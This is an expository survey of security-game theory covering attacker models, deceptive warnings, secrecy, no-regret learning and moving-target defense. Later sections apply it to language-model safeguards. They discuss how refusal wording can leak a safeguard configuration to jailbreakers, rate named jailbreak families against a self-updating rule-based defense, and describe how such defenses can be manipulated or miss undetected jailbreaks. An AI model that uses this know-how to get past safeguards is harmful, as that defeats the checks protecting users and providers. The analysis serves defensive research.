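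*y*ᵢ = exp(−λ(*R*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ)*c*ᵢ).

The expression then contains only multiples of *y*ᵢ and of *y*ᵢ ln *y*ᵢ, and is bowl-shaped, with a single minimum that standard software can find. If the minimum is zero or less, the algorithm raises its guess. Otherwise, it lowers the guess. Each step halves the range in which the best payoff can lie.

The substitution fails when guards must follow fixed tours, because the equations that link tours to coverage are no longer linear in the new variables. For such cases, a second algorithm, PASAQ, keeps the guessing but replaces each curve with a chain of *K* straight segments. This turns each step into a mixed-integer linear program like the one in DOBSS. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*, and in tests the results were nearly as good as GOSAQ's once *K* exceeded 10. The Coast Guard's PROTECT system plans harbor patrols with PASAQ, which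 does not assume a perfectly rational attacker.

### Language models as attackers

Researchers have started to fit the same formulas to language models. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, had four models play 144 small games. Three of the models did not reason before answering. They chose an action more often the more it would earn against a random opponent, as quantal response predicts, and were about twice as sensitive to differences in earnings as people were. GPT-OSS, which does reason first, was about as sensitive as people but behaved more like a player who thinks ahead about what the opponent will do.

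*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) used a game of bluffing and challenging and could estimate λ for five models, with values from 0.53 to 1.11. But assuming that each model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well, so the fitted λ is weak evidence that the models were weighing payoffs. The wording of the game could matter more than the incentives. When GPT-4o-mini held a low number, it bluffed 8% of the time under one description of the game and about two thirds of the time under two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59% under all three.

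*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice. When the payoffs gave that player no reason to prefer either action, the models almost always took whichever the prompt listed first. Because Foster varied the order, the pooled answers split evenly, as quantal response would predict, even though the choice under any one wording was nearly certain. A defender who fitted λ to the pooled answers would miss a bias that she could exploit and that every copy of the same model might share.

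Language models are also poor at randomizing. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models could work out the right mixture and still fail to follow it, and Foster found that most models remained exploitable even with a random-number tool. This is a serious weakness in a defender, but an attacker who has seen the defender's mixture doesn't need to randomize. He only has to compare expected payoffs, which is simple arithmetic once the coverage and the stakes are known.

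None of these experiments had a language model choose a target after seeing how often the defender guards each one. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) comes closer, with a framework in which language models play both leader and follower, and applies it to spearphishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim). The framework replaces payoff maximization with whatever a prompted model decides, so it does not show how close those decisions are to a best response. Until someone measures this, a defender who expects automated attackers takes a risk by relying on a λ fitted to people, because an attacker that chooses closer to optimally could exploit the way she has shifted her coverage.

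## What a defender reveals through signals, warnings and secrecy

So far, the defender has made her mixture public and kept each draw secret. She can also reveal something about the draw. Police who patrol a highway only occasionally can put up a "speed checks in progress" sign on days with a patrol and on some days without one. Drivers will slow down if the sign is true often enough, and the police can use game theory to work out how often it can be false.

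### Warnings that are sometimes false

*Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) adds a second stage to the security game. The defender first commits to a probability distribution over guard allocations and a rule for sending signals, then draws an allocation. The attacker knows the distribution and the rule but not the draw. He picks a target and approaches it, and the defender sends him a signal that depends on whether a guard is there. He then attacks or leaves.

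Suppose a defender covers a target with probability 0.4. The attacker gets 1 for attacking the target when it is uncovered, −1 for attacking it when it is covered, and 0 for staying away. Without signals, he expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from attacking, so he attacks and succeeds 60% of the time.

Now suppose the defender always warns him when the target is covered, and also warns him two thirds of the time when it is not:

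| Target | Signal | Probability | Attacker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Warning | 0.4 | Leaves |
| Uncovered | Warning | 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 | Leaves |
| Uncovered | None | 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 | Attacks and succeeds |

Half of all warnings are true, so an attacker who ignores one expects a payoff of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The model assumes that he leaves when he expects no gain. Successful attacks fall from 60% to 20% without any extra guards.

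The attacker is no worse off, however. He gets 1 on the 20% of occasions without a warning and 0 otherwise, so he still expects 0.2. The defender gains only if her losses are not the mirror image of his gains. Suppose a successful attack costs her 2 and catching him is worth 1 to her:

| Defender's rule | Successful attacks | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff | Defender's payoff if zero-sum |
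|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | 60% | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| True warnings only | 60% | 0.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| True and false warnings, as above | 20% | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Complete honesty is the worst policy here because the attacker learns exactly when he can attack safely. Mixing in false warnings halves the defender's loss compared with silence, but doesn't reduce it in the zero-sum version.

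In general, let *c* be the coverage probability, *R* the attacker's reward for success and *P* the size of his penalty for failure. When he would attack without signals, the highest rate of false warnings that still deters him is

*cP* / ((1 − *c*)*R*).

More than two kinds of signal would not help, because if two signals lead the attacker to do the same thing, the defender can replace them with one.

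The gain from signaling can be very large when the defender has almost enough guards to deter an attack. Suppose 99 air marshals protect 200 equally important flights, with the same payoffs as above. Each flight has a marshal 49.5% of the time, so an attacker expects a payoff of only 0.01, but he still attacks, and the defender loses 0.515 on average. One more marshal would deter him. With only 99, the defender can have captains announce a marshal on every flight that has one and on 98% of the flights that do not. The attacker then leaves 99% of the time, and the defender's average loss falls to 0.02.

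These results depend on the defender following her own rule. Once she knows that a target is uncovered, she would always prefer to warn. But if every approach brought a warning, the attacker would learn nothing from it and would attack as before. Xu and colleagues argue that she will keep to the rule because attackers would otherwise stop trusting the signals. The results also require that the attacker cannot see whether a guard is there. The attacker's tie between attacking and leaving after a warning is less of a problem in theory, because the defender can make leaving strictly better for him by giving slightly fewer false warnings. Lowering the rate of false warnings from 67% to 60% raises successful attacks only from 20% to 24%.

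### When signals help the defender

The attacker can always ignore the defender's signals, so they cannot lower his expected payoff. In a zero-sum game the defender's payoff is the negative of his, so signals cannot raise hers.

In other games, the defender gains by avoiding attacks that are bad for her and worthless to him. After a well-designed warning, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and leaving. She benefits if she would rather he left. If *L* is her loss from a successful attack and *G* is her gain from catching him, this is true when

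*L*/*R* > *G*/*P*.

Both ratios are 1 in a zero-sum game. The left side is larger when, for example, a destroyed aircraft hurts the defender more than it benefits the attacker, or when prison hurts the attacker more than his capture benefits the defender.

If the inequality goes the other way, signals can help the defender lure an attacker who would otherwise stay away. Suppose she loses only 1 if an attack on a decoy succeeds and gains 2 if she catches the attacker, whose payoffs are still 1 and −1. At a coverage of 0.4, he attacks and she expects 0.2. At 0.6, he stays away and she gets nothing, so the extra coverage hurts her. But she can warn him on a third of the occasions when the decoy is covered and stay silent otherwise. When she is silent, the decoy is equally likely to be covered or uncovered, so he is indifferent between attacking and staying away. If he then attacks, she expects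 0.4 overall.

Xu and colleagues proved that with the best signals, extra coverage at a target never lowers the defender's payoff there, which keeps the calculation easy. For each target, a linear program finds the highest coverage at which the attacker would still choose that target, and another finds the highest coverage that leaves him no profitable target. The defender then compares the results. The best patrol mixture with signals can differ from the best one without them, so she may do better by choosing patrols and signals together than by adding warnings to an existing schedule.

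### Different signals for different attackers

A defender who faces several types of attacker can gain more by sending each type its own signal. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, by Xu, Freeman and colleagues, illustrates this with a large firm that wants to keep a start-up out of its market. The start-up makes product 1 with probability 0.55 and product 2 with probability 0.45. It stays out if the probability that the firm's only research team is working on the same product is at least 2/3 for product 1 or 1/2 for product 2. The firm cannot meet both thresholds, so without signals it keeps out only the first type, 55% of the time.

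The firm can do better if it learns the start-up's type after assigning the team. It assigns the team by a fair coin toss, which is enough to keep out the second type without any signal. It tells the first type to stay out whenever the team is on product 1, and half the time when the team is on product 2. When the first type hears this message, there is a two-thirds chance that the team is on product 1, which is just enough to keep it out. The first type therefore stays out three quarters of the time, and the firm succeeds about 86% of the time overall.

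When the firm has to ask the start-up for its type, the second type would lie to get the more informative message. A more complicated rule removes the incentive to lie and succeeds about 78% of the time. (The paper's own figures are 0.875 and 0.773, which are correct if the two types are equally likely.)

If every type must receive the same signal, the firm gains nothing from signaling. After each signal, the start-up believes the firm is playing some mixed strategy, and the firm could have committed to the best of those strategies from the start. The air marshals' case differs because the service cannot cover every flight half the time, and the attacker hears only the announcement on the flight he has boarded.

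Finding the defender's best mixture against several attacker types is NP-hard without signals, but a single linear program solves it when the defender can send separate signals and the list of actions is short. The problem generally remains NP-hard even with signals in security games, where there are too many possible guard assignments to list.

### Hiding the number of guards

Police also use plainclothes officers and unmarked cars, which conceal how many guards there are. Guo, An and colleagues compared this kind of secrecy with public commitment in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*. In their example, a police station protects three districts, A, B and C, which are worth 12, 12 and 2 to an attacker. The game is zero-sum, and a failed attack is worth 0 to both sides. The station has one patrol on half of all days and two on the rest, and the attacker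 knows these odds.

| | Station's payoff with one patrol | Station's payoff with two patrols | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patrols public | −6 | −1.5 | −3.75 |
| Second patrol hidden | −6 | 0 | −3 |

If the attacker knows the station has two patrols, it has to spread them over all three districts, because he would attack C if A and B were fully protected. If the station hides the second patrol, he sees one patrol every day. The patrols then cover A and B half the time on weak days and always on strong days, or 75% of the time on average. Attacking either is worth 3 to him, more than he could get at C, so he attacks A or B and always fails on strong days.

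The result can reverse if the game is not zero-sum. Suppose the station gets 8 for catching the attacker in district C. On a day with two patrols, it can steer him there by committing publicly, which earns it 0.5, while secrecy still earns 0. Guo and colleagues compared the two policies in random games with 20 targets. They rated how strongly the two sides' interests conflicted on a scale from 0, for unrelated payoffs, to 1, for a zero-sum game. They tested games rated from 0.8 to 1, and secrecy was better on average only above about 0.93.

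They argue that many real conflicts are this close to zero-sum, which would help explain why police use both methods. The exact threshold depends on how they generated the games, but the direction of the result fits the theory of warnings. In a zero-sum game, anything the attacker learns about the draw can only hurt the defender, but disclosure becomes useful when both sides want to avoid some of the same outcomes.

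### How people respond to false warnings

The warning rule makes the attacker indifferent between going on and withdrawing, and relies on him to withdraw. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, tested this with 290 online workers. Each played an employee trying to steal data from one of six computers, two of which had a security analyst watching. Players saw each computer's reward, penalty and chance of being watched, then picked one. Whether or not they received a warning, they could then go on or withdraw. Each player did this 100 times and was paid two cents a point.

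The researchers set the rate of false warnings with the formula above. For a computer with a reward of 8, a penalty of 5 and a 51% chance of being watched, players received a false warning 65% of the time when nobody was watching. Over the whole game, players could expect a warning about two thirds of the time, and half of the warnings were false.

| Condition | Attacks by people | Prediction for a perfect optimizer |
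|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 98.4% | 100% |
| True and false warnings | 79.4% | 33% |
| The same, with the rate of false warnings stated | 81.1% | 33% |

The warnings reduced attacks by about a fifth, far less than the theory predicts. Players who received a warning still attacked almost three quarters of the time, and telling them how often the warnings were false made no significant difference. Cranford and colleagues explain this with a model of memory in which a player who successfully calls a bluff expects to succeed again, and continues to expect this despite later losses.

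Players also had little incentive to learn because, by design, attacking after a warning earns zero on average, the same as withdrawing. The total points earned did not differ between the three groups. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people lose points by misjudging warnings, but strong evidence against relying on attackers to break ties in the defender's favor.

A defender might restore trust by giving only true warnings for a while. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues tried this with 99 players, adjusting the warnings to each person's record of attacks. People obeyed the warnings more often, but the defender's score improved only slightly, because periods without false warnings left more unwatched computers open to attack. About 44% of the players attacked at least 95% of the time, even when nearly all their warnings were true. Many of them said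 in a survey that they ignored the warnings.

Giving fewer warnings may work better against human attackers. In *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, Cooney, Wang and colleagues kept the share of false warnings the same but sometimes gave no warning even when a target was covered. In the example with a coverage of 0.4, if the defender cut all warnings by a quarter, an attacker who received no warning would fail a quarter of the time. Against a perfect optimizer, this would raise successful attacks from 20% to 30%. Against people, Cooney and colleagues report that giving fewer warnings increased obedience to them and improved the defender's results. Their best versions used machine learning to choose a different warning frequency for each target.

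Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, found something similar when they made the signals unreliable. After adjusting the rate of false warnings to compensate for the unreliability, they removed 30% of the warnings at random and added one on 10% of the occasions without a warning. The 101 players attacked less often than players had under the standard rule. Surprisingly, being caught without a warning seems to have made them more cautious when they saw a warning, but not when they saw none. The instructions had told them that the absence of a warning always meant they were safe, so part of the effect may come from breaking that promise, which a real defender could not keep doing for long.

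### What a refusal message reveals

A message refusing a request to a language model is also a signal. Suppose a provider randomly assigns each user one of several safeguard configurations. If the model's own refusals and each filter's block messages are worded differently, the wording reveals part of the user's configuration, which helps an attacker narrow down which safeguard he has to get past.

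In a simple case, a provider uses two configurations equally often, and an attacker has one jailbreak that works only on the first and another that works only on the second. If he doesn't know which configuration he faces, his first attempt succeeds half the time. If the wording of an earlier refusal identified the configuration, and it hasn't changed since, his next attempt always succeeds. Using the same refusal message for both configurations removes this clue, but he may still be able to tell them apart by other differences in how they behave.

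A false warning, such as a claim that a safeguard has flagged the conversation, is less promising. Warnings deter people who have something to lose, and someone whose jailbreak fails often loses little more than the time spent typing it. In the example with a coverage of 0.4, cutting the attacker's penalty from 1 to 0.1 lowers the highest useful rate of false warnings from 67% to 7%, and 56% of attacks still succeed. Suspending accounts would raise the penalty, but only for people who cannot easily open new ones. False warnings would also reach honest users.

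The main reason to send detailed messages is that they help honest users. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose gains nothing from a bare refusal, but an explanation might help her rephrase the question or appeal. The provider wants her to succeed, so it shares an interest with her that it doesn't share with a jailbreaker. She needs to know which rule her request appeared to break, but rarely which filter caught it. A provider can therefore explain the rule in detail and use the same words whichever safeguard acted. The message then depends on the request and not on which configuration was randomly chosen, as long as every configuration enforces the same rules. If one configuration blocks a question that another answers, a user can learn something about which one he has from whether he is refused, even if the wording is always the same.

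## Defenders who learn over repeated attacks

All the mixtures so far depend on the attacker's payoffs, which experts had to estimate for the Los Angeles police. When attacks are frequent, as in poaching or fare evasion, the defender can instead adjust her mixture as attacks happen. She could fit a model such as quantal response to past attacks, but other learning methods have guarantees that hold even if no such model fits.

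### Regret and multiplicative weights

A learning defender can't expect to do as well as someone who knew every attack in advance, so it is fairer to compare her with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. *Regret* is her total loss minus that strategy's total loss. If she loses 3,050 over 10,000 rounds and the best of five fixed strategies would have lost 3,000, her regret is 50, or 0.005 per round. With a *no-regret* algorithm, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. Her losses may still be high if all the fixed strategies are bad.

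The obvious method is for the defender to use whichever strategy has lost least so far. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of how badly this can fail. One strategy loses 0.5 in the first round and then 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while another loses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. After the first round, the defender always switches to the strategy that is about to lose. Over 10,000 rounds she loses almost 10,000, while either strategy alone would have lost about 5,000. An attacker who can predict her choices could cause this deliberately.

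The *multiplicative-weights* algorithm, also called Hedge, avoids this by randomizing and by changing its probabilities gradually:

1. Give each of the *K* strategies a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw a strategy with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, work out what every strategy would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each strategy's weight by exp(−η × its loss), and start the next round.

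The learning rate η controls how fast the weights change. De Rooij and colleagues derive a best value of √(8 ln *K* / *T*) for *K* strategies and *T* rounds, which is about 0.036 for five strategies and 10,000 rounds. Each of the five strategies starts with a 20% probability of being drawn. If one of them loses 1 in the first round and the others lose nothing, its probability falls to 19.4%. If a strategy has lost 100 more than the leader, it is about 1/36 as likely as the leader to be drawn.

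The guarantee comes from tracking the total weight. If the learner expects to lose *h* in a round, the total weight shrinks by a factor of at most exp(−η*h* + η²/8), meaning that what remains is no more than this fraction of what was there before. After *T* rounds and a total expected loss of *H*, the total weight is therefore at most *K* exp(−η*H* + η²*T*/8). But it can't be less than the weight of the best strategy, which is exp(−η*L*\*) if that strategy has lost *L*\*. Comparing the two gives

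*H* − *L*\* ≤ ln *K* / η + η*T* / 8.

A higher learning rate reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, and it is then √(*T* ln *K* / 2). With five strategies and 10,000 rounds, the learner loses at most about 90 more than the best of the five, or 0.009 per round. This bound holds on average over her draws, even if her opponent knows all the weights, as long as he doesn't know the current draw.

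### Why security games are harder

Multiplicative weights requires a finite list of strategies and knowledge of each strategy's loss after every round. In a security game, the defender chooses among infinitely many mixed strategies, and the attacker's choice depends on which one the defender uses.

Suppose one guard protects two targets. An attacker gains 2 from target 1 or 1 from target 2 if it is unguarded, but the defender doesn't know these numbers. A successful attack costs her 1 at target 1 and 10 at target 2. If *c* is the coverage probability of target 1, the attacker expects 2(1 − *c*) there and *c* at target 2, so he switches targets at *c* = 2/3:

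| *c* | Target attacked | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.66 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 6.70 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 7.50 |

The defender's loss falls slowly as *c* rises and then jumps to twenty times its previous level. Because of such jumps, she can infer little about nearby mixtures from the result of one. She also sees only the attack that happened, so if she guards target 1 half the time and the attacker hits it, she can't tell what he would have done at *c* = 0.7. She can't solve this by working out which guard placement would have stopped the attacks she saw, because different coverage would have sent the attackers elsewhere.

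Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, reduce the infinitely many mixtures to a finite list. They assume that the defender knows the *k* types of attacker she may face, but not how often or in what order they will come. Suppose a second type values both targets equally and so switches at *c* = 1/2. Neither type changes its choice within the ranges below 1/2, between 1/2 and 2/3, and above 2/3, so the defender's total loss follows a straight line in each range and is lowest at one end. She only has to consider *c* = 0, *c* = 1 and the values just either side of 1/2 and 2/3. Multiplicative weights can choose among these six mixtures.

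With *n* targets, the ranges become many-sided regions, and the defender considers their corners. The number of corners grows exponentially, but the regret bound depends only on its logarithm. If she learns the attacker's type after each attack, her regret is at most on the order of √(*T**n*²*k* log(*nk*)), for payoffs between −1 and 1.

If she sees only which target he attacked, she has to estimate how common each type is. In the example, any *c* between 1/2 and 2/3 separates the types, because one attacks target 1 and the other attacks target 2. For the general case, Balcan and colleagues divide time into blocks and use *k* test mixtures at random moments in each block. From the responses, they estimate what she would have lost with every other mixture. The tests add to her losses, and the bound rises to the order of *T*^(2/3) *nk* log^(1/3)(*nk*).

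These bounds leave out a constant factor. If it is 1, they come to the following for eight targets and four attacker types, the size of the dog-patrol game at Los Angeles airport:

| Number of attacks | Regret per attack, type revealed | Regret per attack, only the target seen |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.30 | More than 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Since payoffs range from −1 to 1, a bound of more than 2 guarantees nothing. The theorem shows that learning is possible in principle, but it helps little when attacks are rare. Each round also has to last long enough for attackers to learn the current mixture. Balcan and colleagues point out that some no-regret algorithms help by keeping the same mixture for about √*T* rounds at a time.

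The defender does need to know the possible attacker types. Balcan and colleagues prove this with a game in which a guard divides her time between two outer targets and loses nothing only when the attacker chooses a third target between them. Each attacker chooses this middle target only if the guard's division of time falls within an interval specific to that attacker. Each new attacker's interval is one half of the previous attacker's, and the guard can't tell which half. She guesses wrong half the time, but some division lies in every interval, and she would have lost nothing by using it throughout. Her regret is therefore at least *T*/2, whatever learning method she uses.

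Their method also takes exponential time to run. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) proposes a computationally lighter method, which adds random noise to the record of past attackers and uses DOBSS to compute the best mixture against that noisy record.

### Testing a single attacker

If the same attacker keeps returning, the defender can find out his preferences by testing him. In the example with payoffs of 2 and 1, she can repeatedly halve the range in which his switching point may lie:

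| *c* tried | Target attacked | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | 2 | 0.625 to 0.6875 |

After ten tests the range is only 0.001 wide, and she can settle just below 2/3 without knowing his payoffs.

*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) extended this idea to games with many actions. Its algorithm tries random mixtures until it has seen each of the attacker's likely responses. It then searches along lines between mixtures that drew different responses, finds enough points to reconstruct each boundary between responses, and solves the usual linear programs. The number of tests grows with the number of defender actions, and a security game can have trillions of such actions.

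In *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (2014), Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia avoid this by searching over coverage probabilities without mapping the boundaries. Their defender improves her coverage of the targets the attacker has chosen so far and leaves the others unguarded, since guarding targets he never attacks would be a waste. If he attacks a new target, she adds it to the search. For *n* targets, this takes on the order of *n*^6.5 tests. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019) reduced that to the order of *n*³.

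*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that needs only about *n* tests, ignoring logarithmic factors. It applies when patrols can skip any stop, which makes the defender's best commitment a minimax strategy. The best mixture must therefore cover any target the attacker chooses during a test at least as heavily as the test did. The defender raises her lower limit for that target and then tests a mixture in the middle of the remaining possibilities, which usually removes a fixed share of them.

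A defender can lose more by testing an attacker than she gains from what she learns. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) describes a game with two equally likely attacker types. The first values target 1 twice as much as target 2, and the second values them equally. Suppose a successful attack causes the defender a loss of 1,000 at target 1 and 1 at target 2. If she guards target 1 with probability 0.6 and target 2 otherwise, the first attack reveals the attacker's type, but she loses 400 on average if it is the first type. If she guards target 1 with probability slightly above two thirds, both types attack target 2 and she loses about 0.67 on average. Knowing that she faced the second type would save her only about 0.17 per attack, so over a hundred attacks she loses less on average by not testing.

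### Attackers who mislead the learner

Letchford and colleagues assume that each attack comes from a new attacker or from one who thinks only about the current attack. An attacker who expects to return can do better by lying. In the example with payoffs of 2 and 1, suppose he pretends to value both targets equally by attacking target 2 whenever *c* is above 0.5. Over ten tests he has to lie eight times and loses about 3.3. The defender then settles on a *c* near 0.5 instead of 2/3, so the attacker gains an average of 1 instead of 0.67 each time he attacks target 1, and ten more attacks make up for this loss.

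*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) studies this kind of deception in security games. Haghtalab and colleagues propose that the defender react more slowly. They assume that each round of delay multiplies a payoff's value to the attacker by γ, which is below 1, perhaps because he may have to stop. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the defender ignores his latest *D* responses, a lie today can bring him at most γ^*D*/(1 − γ) in future gains. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 70 rounds, this is less than 0.01, so he will not give up more than 0.01 now to mislead her.

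The attacker may still lie when two targets are almost equally good for him. The search algorithm allows for this by leaving a small margin whenever it raises a lower limit. The defender can also collect responses in batches and update only after each batch, which wastes fewer rounds than a simple delay. Her regret is then on the order of *n*(log *T* + 1/(1 − γ)), ignoring further logarithmic factors. Her regret is high against a very patient attacker because the necessary delay grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The delay also makes her slow to react to honest changes in his behavior.

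### When conditions change between attacks

The defender often knows something about current conditions, such as how crowded each terminal is or which animals are migrating. *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (2024) measures the defender's regret against the best fixed rule for turning such information into a mixture. No algorithm can keep the average regret low if an opponent can choose both the conditions and the attackers. Low average regret is possible if one of the two is random, but the total regret was still of order *T*^(2/3) when the defender saw only the attacker's action (*bandit feedback*).

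Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, reduced this to order √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors. For each mixture, they list the defender's payoff against every attacker type. Her average payoff is the sum of these payoffs, weighted by how common each type is. This average jumps as the mixture changes, but it is linear in the list, so standard linear bandit algorithms can learn the weights. Over a million attacks, √*T* is 1,000 and *T*^(2/3) is 10,000, so the improvement is large unless differences in the constant factors offset it.

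In simulated games with four attacker types and 200 rounds, the algorithm clearly outperformed random choice. It needs a finite list of attacker types with known payoffs, and it takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Language-model defenses that update after jailbreaks

A provider can also learn from attacks by collecting successful jailbreaks and changing its safeguards to block similar ones. Rapid-response filters do this soon after a new jailbreak appears, usually by training on the jailbreak and variations of it. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Hu and Hooi (2026) automate the process with written rules instead of retraining.

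Their system first classifies the format of a request, such as a story in which each character tells another story. It then looks up at most two stored rules for that format and decides whether to answer or refuse. After the model answers, the same model, with different instructions, acts as a judge and rates the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10. If the rating is 7 or more, the system writes a new rule against the format, which can block the same trick when someone uses it to ask about another topic.

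Hu and Hooi tested four families of jailbreaks on harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set of 520. The memory was empty at the start of each test. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that succeeded without the defense and with it, according to a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini:

| Jailbreak family | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Gemini-3-Flash-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 14.6% → 3.5% | 28.0% → 3.1% | 25.7% → 0.1% |
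| CodeChameleon | 57.0% → 1.4% | 58.0% → 1.9% | 5.1% → 0.8% |
| ReNeLLM | 27.0% → 1.1% | 20.7% → 0.8% | 28.5% → 0.1% |
| FlipAttack | 30.4% → 0.4% | 45.0% → 0.2% | 10.3% → 0.1% |

On Gemini, attack success rates fell to nearly zero after the first 20 attacks. This is a good result against repeated use of a known trick, but each test used only one family of attacks, so one or two good rules could stop most of the later ones. Hu and Hooi say that the defense also withstood an attack that combined formats to avoid the rules, but they give no success rate for it.

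The defense roughly tripled the number of model calls and made responses take 43% longer. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed within about two points of the originals. However, Qwen's rate of wrongly refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% after all four families. Hu and Hooi blame the classifier rather than the growing memory.

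None of this has a regret guarantee. The security-game theorems require a known list of attacker types, but jailbreakers can invent new formats, and the system has no fixed list of strategies to compare itself with. The system also reacts immediately, which helps against a spreading jailbreak but leaves the system open to manipulation. Someone could put harmful requests in a format that many honest users need, so that if one succeeds, the system starts refusing those users too. The delays that Haghtalab and colleagues recommend would weaken the incentive to do this, but they would also leave known jailbreaks working for longer.

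The most serious gap is that the defender gets no feedback from attacks that succeed undetected. If the judge misses a harmful answer, or the classifier has labeled the request harmless, the system writes no rule and the same jailbreak works again. Even models with bandit feedback assume that the defender sees her own losses.

A defender who misses some successful attacks can learn to favor the worse configuration. Suppose one safeguard configuration lets through 20% of jailbreaks and the judge detects all of them, while another lets through 30% and the judge detects half. The recorded success rates would be 20% and 15%, so multiplicative weights would shift toward the second configuration. Over 10,000 attempts, this would allow more than 900 extra jailbreaks, even though the regret bound for two strategies is about 59.

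A provider could correct the records by having people review a random sample of conversations. No-regret algorithms can work with estimates from such a sample as long as they are right on average. But successful jailbreaks may be too rare for sampling to help much. If one in 100,000 conversations contains a successful jailbreak, reviewers who read 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of finding any.

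## How often to switch configurations when switching costs something

A police commander can send a guard to a different door each night at almost no extra cost. But a website owner who switches databases has to convert and copy all the data first. She therefore has to decide how long to keep each configuration as well as which one to use next.

### The best switching period

Suppose an attacker needs between 0 and 10 days to break a configuration, with every time in that range equally likely, and must start afresh after each switch. A break-in costs the defender 5 a day until the next switch, and a switch costs 1. If she switches every *t* days, where *t* is at most 10, he breaks in with probability *t*/10 in each period. When he does, he has control for *t*/2 days on average. Her expected loss per period is therefore 5 × *t*/10 × *t*/2 = *t*²/4. Adding the cost of the switch and dividing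 by *t* gives an average daily cost of

1/*t* + *t*/4.

| Days between switches | Average daily cost |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.60 |
| Never switching | About 5 |

The best period between switches is two days, though switching twice or half as often raises the cost by only a quarter. In general, if the attacker needs up to *B* days, a break-in costs *L* a day and a switch costs *s*, the best period is √(2*Bs*/*L*). If a switch costs four times as much, it should happen half as often. Switching is no longer worthwhile once a switch costs 25, which equals five days of losses, because a switch delays the attacker by five days on average.

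The average time to break in is not enough to work out the best period. The table compares three cases in which it is five days:

| Time needed to break in | Best period | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always exactly 5 days | Just under 5 days | 0.20 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10 days | 2 days | 1.00 |
| Exponentially distributed | About 1.5 days | 1.35 |

If the time needed for a successful attack follows an exponential distribution, an attacker who hasn't yet succeeded is equally likely to succeed in the next hour however long he has been trying. Many break-ins then happen early, and the defender can't prevent them by switching just in time.

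### When the attacker remembers old configurations

*Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) makes the common assumption that each reconfiguration in moving-target defense effectively resets the attacker's information. This is realistic for a random memory address, which is useless after the next shuffle. It is much less realistic for a website that rotates among a few software stacks, because an exploit for PHP works again when the site returns to PHP.

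Suppose the defender in the example rotates among four configurations, each running for two days at a time, and the attacker keeps his progress on each. After 40 days every configuration has run for ten days, so he has broken all four. He controlled the system for about 20 of those days, and the defender's average daily cost was 3, including the switches. From then on he can use a finished exploit as soon as he recognizes the running configuration. The defender loses 5 a day to break-ins and still pays 0.5 a day for switching, so she would be better off not switching at all.

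A random order does not solve this problem, because the attacker already has an exploit for whatever comes next. He may not even need 40 days, since he can install PHP and MySQL on his own computer and study them. The defender needs new configurations, or repairs that make the old exploits useless, and these cost more than a switch. If each new configuration costs 16, her best option is to introduce one every eight days, at an average daily cost of 4, which is only slightly better than never switching.

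In *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses*, Winterrose, Carter and colleagues (2014) simulated a defender who moves a system between platforms and attackers who plan for these moves by learning in which order to invest in new exploits for those platforms. Against such attackers, a defender should treat a fixed set of configurations as a supply that runs out.

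### FlipIt and hidden takeovers

The defender may not know when the attacker has broken in. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game in which two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, but each move has a cost, and neither knows who has control until making one. Each wants to hold the resource for as long as possible while keeping the total cost of moves low.

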